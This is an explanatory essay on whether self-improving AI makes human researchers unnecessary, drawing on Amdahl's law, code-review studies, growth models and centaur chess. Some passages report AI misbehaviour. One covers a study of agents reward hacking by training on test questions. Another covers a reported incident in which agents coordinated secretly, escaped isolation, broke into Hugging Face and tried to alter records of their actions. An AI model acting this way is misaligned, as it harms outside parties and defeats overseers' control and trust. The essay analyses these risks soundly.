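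Several groups are trying to improve the evaluator along with the system it judges. The survey's most striking example is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of a model's training without human help for several weeks. It detected that new versions were getting record scores on its internal test without doing any better on an external one, and it changed its search accordingly. The result came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. This is good evidence that a system can sometimes catch a faulty evaluator. But people had set its objective, and it could detect the fault only because it had an external score to compare against.

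### Amdahl's law

As Licklider's record of his working time suggested, the work that people still do limits how fast a project can go, even if it is a small part of the total. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 5 days of work that people have to do themselves. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times faster, that part takes 9.5 days and the project takes 14.5, which is about 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 5 days of human work would remain, so the project could never go more than 20 times as fast.

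This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole calculation. If people do a share h of the original work and AI does the rest k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

and the limit, however large k becomes, is 1/h.

| Share people still do | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
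| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast, speeding it up further makes almost no difference while people do half of the work. Reducing the human share matters far more, and each halving of that share doubles the limit on how much AI can speed up research. A company with very fast AI would therefore have a strong incentive to automate whatever its people still did.

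People's work also takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up. In the 14.5-day project, people's 5 days are about a third of the total, up from a twentieth. Researchers might therefore feel more central to the work than ever, even though AI had taken over nearly all of it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the choice of research directions at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but the company doesn't give a measurement for this. Under Amdahl's law, if people kept doing that part at today's speed, research could become at most about 11 times faster if the share is 9 per cent, and 100 times faster if it is 1 per cent. Even at 11 times today's speed, a laboratory could do more than a decade of today's research in a year. Amdahl's law therefore gives strong reason to think that people could set the pace of AI research, but little reason to think that the pace would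 be slow. In one of the three futures Anthropic describes, people choose directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest.

The human share needn't stay fixed. If AI tools halved the 5 days of human work, the limit would double to 40. But when experiments are easier to run, people also have more results to judge. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Hiring more people would let the company run more projects at once, though each project would still have to wait for people to make its decisions.

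*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the time it takes to make better chips would limit the pace of AI progress even if no people were involved. This is a reason to doubt that AI will progress very fast, but it doesn't show that the research needs human researchers.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Programmers usually ask a colleague to read a change before merging it into the shared code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict, but doesn't say how much delay this causes.

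In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at another company, a mid-sized business software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, with AI's help.

The developers had roughly doubled their output after ten months. The total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, even after the researchers allowed for their size.

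The company kept going mainly by relying less on human review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

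Human review is a real bottleneck, but the company could get round it. Its software could run without review, so review was necessary only while the company insisted on it. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that reducing human review caused no sudden collapse in quality. However, the researchers warn that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also studied a single, unusually enthusiastic company that makes customer-support software. A mistake in AI research may be harder to notice than a broken feature.

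AI developers seem to be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

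Defenders of the handover forecast can reply that AI will take over reviewing just as it took over writing. It has already started to. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 to 46 per cent of developers used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 per cent let it comment autonomously. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic checked the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

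The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the result shows that AI review adds something to human review, but not that it could replace it. To show that, Anthropic would also need to know how many bugs Claude would miss that its engineers catch.

Reviewing AI research is harder than looking for ordinary bugs, because an agent can raise its score without doing the task, for instance by training a model on the test questions. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of agents' research work that contained this behaviour, known as reward hacking, and tested whether eight models could find the commands responsible. A typical record had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73 per cent of the hacks in a record, and about 30 per cent of the commands it flagged were not hacks.

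An automated reviewer with that error rate would let many false results through. But the team had inserted the hacks into 128 of the records, so agents' own hacks might be easier or harder to find. The test also compared models only with one another, not with people. A tired person reading a million characters might do worse, and then putting people back in charge of the review wouldn't solve the problem.

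## The case that self-improving AI makes the human role temporary

People hold up AI research only while they do some part of it better than machines can. Those who expect this to end rely on four premises:

1. AI research divides into tasks.
2. AI will come to do each task as well as people do.
3. After that, a person in the process adds delay without adding quality.
4. Competition then removes the person.

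Anyone who accepts all four premises must also accept most of the handover forecast. But each premise needs its own support, and that support comes from different people.

### Who holds each premise

In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that most AI research breaks down into routine work. They say field-changing ideas arrive years apart, and in between people make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark leans towards seeing AI research as more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He thinks AI could automate its own development without inventing radical new ideas.

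The rare ideas may matter out of proportion to their number. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have spent years scaling a worse design. A project also has no list of tasks until someone decides what to try. Clark could answer that deciding what to try is itself a task, but the evaluator problem makes it one of the hardest to train a model to do.

Favaro and Clark suspect that AI will learn good research judgement. Models have already learned to explain why a joke is funny, which they once couldn't do. But Favaro and Clark concede that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement.

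Clark's essay gives a 30 per cent chance of automated AI research for 2027, alongside the forecast Axios reported of more than 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect it in 2026, though he thinks a small model might train its own successor within a year or two. He favours 2028 over 2027 because he thinks the research needs some creativity that AI hasn't yet shown. If 2028 ends without automated AI research, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

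The percentages are one well-informed person's judgements and did not come from a model. Axios also points out that such warnings help Anthropic's reputation as the responsible AI company. Clark's milestone is a system that could plausibly build its own successor, whether or not it does, so a company might reach it and still employ researchers.

Some of Clark's doubts already look dated. He noted that AI had not produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since AlphaGo, a Go program, surprised experts with its 37th move in one game. *From AGI to ASI* now lists a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. These are good evidence of originality in mathematics, but weaker evidence about AI research, where no proof checker can confirm that a direction was worth taking.

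The premise that human review only adds delay requires AI to do more than match people. A reviewer who is no better than the AI still improves the result if she catches different mistakes. Her review adds only delay once her changes stop improving the work on average, which could happen well after AI matches her on tests.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, comes closest to accepting the premise about competition. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he believes humanity will inevitably build such AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which, according to Clark, has raised $500 million to automate AI research. Anthropic likewise worries that any developer who quietly kept working during a pause could take the lead.

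Competition gives companies a strong motive to automate, but other people make the rules they compete under. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that companies have actually automated. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed for some time after AI can match them on quality and cost. The belief that self-improving AI is inevitable also helps bring it about, since every company that builds it because others will gives those others the same reason to build it.

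### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the first future Anthropic describes, progress stalls. More computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or the industry might run short of chips or electricity. AI would still change the economy as more people used existing models, but research would need people until someone found a new approach. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving.

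In the second scenario, people still choose directions and judge AI's work, and a company of 100 people might do what now takes 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading this way.

In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their successors without people. The pace of progress would then depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. People would spend most of their effort on oversight and checking the output of a growing "virtual lab". Anthropic calls this plausible but gives no date or probability.

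The second scenario is human-in-the-loop research on a vast scale. It could last for years or only a few months, and Anthropic doesn't say which. The third also leaves people some work, since somebody still has to decide whether the laboratory's output is acceptable.

### Labour, judgement, checking and authority

People currently play four roles in AI research. They supply labour, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgement about which problems matter and when to give up. They check whether results are real and systems are safe. They also have authority, meaning the right and the practical power to set the goal, refuse a result or stop the work.

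Better AI can end the need for people's labour, judgement and checking, but it can't end their authority in the same way, because authority doesn't depend on being best at the work. A patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. People lose authority over AI research only if they give it up or something takes it from them.

People can give up their authority over AI research without deciding to. A manager who has approved the last thousand proposals without finding a fault may stop reading them. The human roles in research also depend on one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Someone who can no longer tell a good result from a bad one still has the right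 to reject it, but has little basis for doing so.

AI systems might also take control. Chan and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. For a time, people lost authority over those agents without anyone choosing to hand it over. OpenAI later contained the agents, so people kept their authority over the company's research as a whole.

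Clark worries about smaller failures that build up. If a method for keeping AI's aims in line with people's were 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation, and the errors accumulated, its accuracy would fall to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and roughly 60 per cent after 500. Real errors might cancel out or grow faster, so the figures only illustrate why people might want to keep checking even after AI does everything else.

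### When automated research sustains itself

Even if AI takes over both the labour and the judgement in research, progress will speed up only if the supply of AI systems doing research grows fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Let A now stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Economists often describe its growth like this:

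dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L and dividing by A gives

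growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows if λ is smaller, and continues at a constant percentage rate if they are equal.

This example uses invented values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. When A doubles, having twice as many AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while harder ideas multiply it by 0.71. The net effect is to raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If β is 0.75 instead, the growth rate falls, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

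If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take 7.5 years in the first case and 16.7 in the second. In the first case the equation also gives infinitely many doublings within 15 years, which no real system achieves. *From AGI to ASI* observes that such growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve long before then, and that nobody knows at what point automated AI research would level off.

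In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find so quickly that steady progress has required more and more researchers. Progress may be easier to sustain in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of the field, with considerable uncertainty. They calculate that at those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

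That timetable depends on how long the early doublings take, as well as on the ratio. In the first illustration λ/β is also 1.2, yet if the first doubling took a year, the pace would need more than 13 years to rise tenfold. For the pace to rise that much in a year and a half, the early doublings would have to take months or less. That might happen, because full automation could add a huge workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as today's systems.

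The equation also assumes that enough AI researchers can make up for any lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this kind of assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing. Cheaper copies help only with tasks AI can already do, so a huge workforce could still be stuck on a task that none of its members can do.

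### If people or chips remain essential

Research may also need something in fixed supply, such as the judgement of a few hundred experts or a given stock of chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether AI labour can partly make up for it. If the fixed input has weight s in the research effort and AI labour has weight 1 − s, progress accelerates only when λ × (1 − s) is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a fixed input with a weight above one-sixth prevents acceleration.

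If nothing can substitute for the fixed input, extra AI labour eventually stops helping. Amdahl's law describes this limit for a single project, but here the limit recurs at every doubling and gets worse, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effective research effort no longer grows.

| Research effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
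|---|---|---|
| All from AI, β = 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.5 years |
| All from AI, β = 0.75 | 1.11 | 16.7 years |
| β = 0.5, fixed input with a weight of one-third | 1.07 | 13.9 years |
| β = 0.5, fixed input that nothing can replace | 1.41 | 75 years |

All four rows use λ = 0.6, and the last assumes that the fixed input limits research from the start.

The mathematics is the same whether the scarce input is people or chips, but only a continuing need for people would mean that AI hadn't taken over the research.

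### What economists have estimated

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

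The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can replace chips with researchers. If it is above 1, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the company needs both, and progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

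Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could replace computing quite easily. Their second counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. As models grew, the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. This calculation gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

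The second result is less informative than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses the same figures and ignores the growth of models, which probably increases the computing each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu identify the right quantity to measure but give little reason to prefer either estimate.

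How well AI can learn from small experiments might also matter. Whitfill and Wu assume that a researcher's ability to extrapolate from small models to large ones stays constant. If AI became much better at this, each unit of computing would yield more useful experiments, and good judgement would ease the shortage of chips.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that chips and money stay fixed. In their model, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, so better software can speed up chip design and better chips can speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

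They ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, growth reached a singularity, meaning infinite output in the equations, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. The simulation shows that a feedback loop too weak to accelerate through software alone might do so if AI also automates work in the rest of the economy. But it assumes that software research is fully automated, so it can't support the premise that AI will learn every task.

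Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency grows when research effort grows, how much more research effort a more capable model provides, and how much more capable a model becomes when efficiency grows. The feedback is strong enough if the product is greater than 1.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second would then have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

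Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point.

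However, the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Estimates of growth in software efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If tenfold were right and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point and the engineers' fourfold gain would exceed it. But OpenAI recently reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, each increase in effort may be producing less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold would be higher.

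Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each new point to rise, and say they can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The evidence for a rising trend is better than the evidence for where the threshold lies. The economists' papers also aren't independent, because Whitfill, Wu and Halperin all worked on the paper with Cunningham.

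Acceleration might begin and then fade. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before, and the acceleration would end there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster. Some of that work can bring only limited gains, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

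Progress could also be fast but narrow. AI might become excellent at the optimisation problems that improve AI, but much worse at noticing which new abilities would be worth having. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, although a narrow system might happen to find a method that lets AI learn new subjects from little data. Narrow acceleration would leave people with the work that is hardest to check, including some of the judgement that AI research depends on.

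### Why speed doesn't settle who is needed

A slow self-improvement loop could still end the need for human researchers. In the illustration with β at 0.75, progress keeps slowing down, but no human contributes to it.

People could also stay in charge of a fast loop in which AI did all the research. A government might require every new model to pass an outside review before it could train its successor, even if the human reviewers had no part in designing the model.

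Keeping that authority would delay development proportionally more as the loop sped up. A four-week review adds about 8 per cent to the time needed for a new generation that takes a year to develop, but 80 per cent if development takes five weeks. The pressure to shorten or skip the review would therefore be greatest when AI was changing fastest. Reviewers could use AI to work faster, but then their authority would partly depend on whether they could trust that AI.

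### Proposals to pace AI development

Several people who expect AI to take over research also want to control how fast it happens. Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and safety research can keep up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but a system for checking them doesn't yet exist. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic "urging an industrywide pause", which is stronger than what the company wrote.

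Such a system would be hard to build. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other purposes. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements, but notes that earlier verification systems took decades to develop. A single company could pause immediately, though Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

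Chan and colleagues propose that governments first find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require developers to report how much of their research AI does, how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and who decides to give AI systems a larger role. Independent auditors could check the reports. Governments would also prepare ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion before one began, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow afterwards.

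The 22 people who signed that proposal include Clark, Clune and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Clark expects research without people to become possible within a few years, and Clune calls self-improving AI inevitable, yet both want people to keep a say in how it develops. These views are consistent, because whether AI can do the research is a separate question from who should control it.

The proposals are good evidence that people in leading companies want to keep authority over AI research, but weak evidence that they will succeed. Companies that call for shared restraint keep competing while they wait for it. People outside the AI industry also have some control. Local opposition in the United States helped cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If progress still depends on building more data centres, local communities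 can slow it down.

A few people could also keep control of AI research while most have no say in it. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever controlled the most capable systems might be able to out-think and out-manoeuvre courts, legislatures and rival states.

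## What happens to human–machine teams as the machines improve

A company has a practical reason to keep people in AI research as long as people and AI together do better work than AI alone. Chess gives some idea of how long that might last. Machines overtook the best chess players decades ago, and people have played with them as partners since 1998.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and machines played as partners instead. He tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player used a PC running chess software, and Kasparov called the format advanced chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3.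 Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both sides were teams, the match couldn't show whether either would have beaten a computer playing alone.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use computers, books, grandmasters or any other help. The favourite was Hydra, a chess supercomputer developed in Abu Dhabi. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), one version of Hydra played the main stage without human help, scored 3.5 out of 8 and came 24th of 43. A newer version with human help scored 4 and came 16th.

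The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher. They won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster who had computers and a strong human colleague, ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked at most three moves to consider, based on their own experience or on agreement among the engines (chess programs). Each investigated different moves, and they compared the promising ones across engines. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, partly because Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the site. In the third game of the final, they surprised the grandmaster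 with a move Stephen had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. Later in that game, they rejected the move that nearly all the engines ranked first. They won, but one win can't show that their choice was better.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a machine but a worse process. The idea spread beyond chess, and by 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, was talking about "centaur warfighting".

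That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. With 43 entrants and only eight games each in the main stage, the winner probably had some luck. The two Hydra entries finished half a point apart, and the one with human help ran software that its developers had installed two days earlier and hadn't fully tested. Still, the result shows that a useful partner doesn't have to be a strong player, since Cramton and Stephen would have had little chance against the engines on their own computers.

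### When people stopped adding value

Teams kept winning for the next two years, but engines playing alone were close behind. Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won and that a 32-processor computer called Mission Control came sixth. According to Nickel, three copies of Rybka had reached the tie-breaks of the June 2006 event without human help, although none qualified for the final.

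The organisers had lengthened the games for that event to give people more time for analysis (ChessBase, *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, 2006). Players later asked for even longer games, mainly because they thought the extra time might give people a better chance to contribute (*ChessBase's Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). This suggests that people were already struggling to add much at faster speeds.

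The most informative figures come from a tournament that Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, directed in 2014. Before each round, its 30 entrants chose whether to play as a human–machine team or let an engine play alone. Nickel counted 96 games between teams and engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds (*The Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The teams won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

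Part of that lead came from playing White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. Teams scored about 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so they would have scored about 54 per cent if they had played each colour equally often. If teams and engines had been equally strong, one side or the other would still have done at least that well by chance about one time in eight. Nickel attributed the teams' advantage mainly to the opening, where people could prepare in advance. The advantage almost vanished when a team gained nothing from the opening.

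Better hardware may also have made up for the lack of a human partner. A private engine running on powerful computers won 4 games against teams, lost 4 and drew 22. Even the engines that played alone had some human help, because people had prepared their opening moves.

The final standings are less useful than these direct games. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, the participant Ozymandia pointed out that missed games and human blunders affected the results, and that reaching the top depended heavily on beating the weakest entrants.

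In a 2017 freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, an engine came first and the best human–machine team came third. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and convincingly beat a world-champion program. This showed that an engine could become stronger than its best rivals without people supplying their knowledge of the game, though AlphaZero didn't play against human–machine teams.

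People may have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a 2017 game in which he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new opening move that he had thought of himself and confirmed with a computer. In another game, he rejected the move the engines recommended because he knew it led to a drawn ending, and found another that won.

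Edwards says this changed within about two years, as players adopted engines based on neural networks. He won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner, a much earlier champion, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a win.

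People could still be contributing even when most games in a tournament are drawn. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, so two almost perfect teams will usually draw even if one has a much better human partner. A former highly ranked player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* that people can still find mistakes in opening books and lead opponents into them. That may be true, but as opponents check their openings with stronger engines, there are fewer such mistakes to exploit.

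In timed chess games, human–machine teams probably had a small advantage over engines in 2014 and had lost it by about 2017. In correspondence chess, people may have added something until the early 2020s. There is strong evidence that people's contribution shrank, but only weak evidence for these approximate dates, because none of the tournaments repeatedly matched a team against its own engine on equal hardware.

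According to *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern estimated that such partnerships last at most ten years in any field before people become "only a liability". By Kasparov's account, chess computers had become too strong for people to play against by about 2004. If teams lost their advantage between 2014 and 2017, it lasted 10 to 13 years after 2004, so Gwern's limit is slightly too short even for timed chess.

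### When overriding the machine helps

A person who always accepts the machine's answer does as well as the machine, apart from any time she wastes. To do better, she has to override it in the right cases:

team's accuracy = machine's accuracy + o × (h − q)

Here o is the share of cases in which she overrides the machine, h is how often she is right in those cases, and q is how often the machine would have been right in them. The team beats its machine only if h is greater than q. The formula doesn't include how often she would be right alone, so a weak chess player can improve on a strong engine's results.

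Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 per cent right. If a person overrode 100 answers at random, she would correct about 5 mistakes and make about 95 right answers wrong, and accuracy would fall to 86 per cent.

Now suppose she is good at spotting mistakes. She overrides 80 per cent of the machine's wrong answers and only 5 per cent of its right ones. She corrects 40 of its 50 mistakes but spoils 47 or 48 of its 950 right answers. The team gets about 94.3 per cent right, slightly less than the 95 per cent the machine gets alone.

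| Machine alone | Mistakes she corrects per 1,000 | Right answers she spoils per 1,000 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 92.0% |
| 90% | 80 | 45 | 93.5% |
| 95% | 40 | 47.5 | 94.3% |
| 99% | 8 | 49.5 | 94.9% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She helps until the machine's accuracy reaches about 94 per cent. After that she makes the result worse, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The team's accuracy keeps rising, so she might not notice that she is doing harm. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate and she still catches 80 per cent of its mistakes, she must override fewer than about 1 in 120 of its right answers to improve the result.

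She could also remain useful by overriding the machine only when she has information it lacks. A doctor, for example, might notice a symptom that nobody entered into the system. If she overrode 20 of the 1,000 answers for such reasons and was right on 18 of them, while the machine would have been right on 2, the team's accuracy would rise from 95 to 96.6 per cent. Some mistakes also matter more than others, so a hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who wrongly changes several minor answers but corrects one that would have been fatal.

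People can also make the opposite mistake and trust the machine too much. In one of the 2014 games, a player followed several engines that rated the position as a draw and missed a winning check. Nickel later found that one of those engines, running on an ordinary computer, showed that the check won after only three minutes of analysis. The player could have improved the result without a better idea of his own by letting that engine analyse the position for longer.

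### Teams in medicine, forecasting and other work

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments provided 370 comparisons between a human–AI team and either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

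Human–AI teams tended to do worse than the better of the two working alone on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. Working together usually improved the result when the person was better than the AI, and worsened it when the AI was better. On average, teams still beat people working alone, so AI made people more capable even where their involvement made the AI less accurate.

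This is good evidence that people often fail to meet the override condition, since they could have matched the better AI systems by accepting every answer. But the experiments predate today's models, and we can't infer much from the average about a practised team with a good process. The effect of better AI on the result is also uncertain, because it gives people less to add on decisions but might make them more productive at creative work.

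Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* to examine whether a better AI system always improves the team that uses it. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to spend on each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, a better system lets her complete more projects successfully.

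If she overrates the AI, she may reduce her effort so much that a better system lowers the team's total output. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. In a simpler, invented example, a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, so the team gets 950 right. The next machine gets 940 right, but the reviewer assumes it no longer needs checking, so the team's result falls to 940.

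In the model, underrating the AI slows the team's improvement but doesn't reverse it. Companies can respond by giving workers accurate information about what the AI can do, or by making them bear some of its cost so that they use it more selectively. Qi and Wang report no experiment of their own, so the model shows how a better machine could produce a worse team but not how often that happens.

People misjudge how much AI helps them. Qi and Wang cite METR's 2025 trial with experienced software developers, who expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed they had saved time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but people may be no better at judging how much the tools help.

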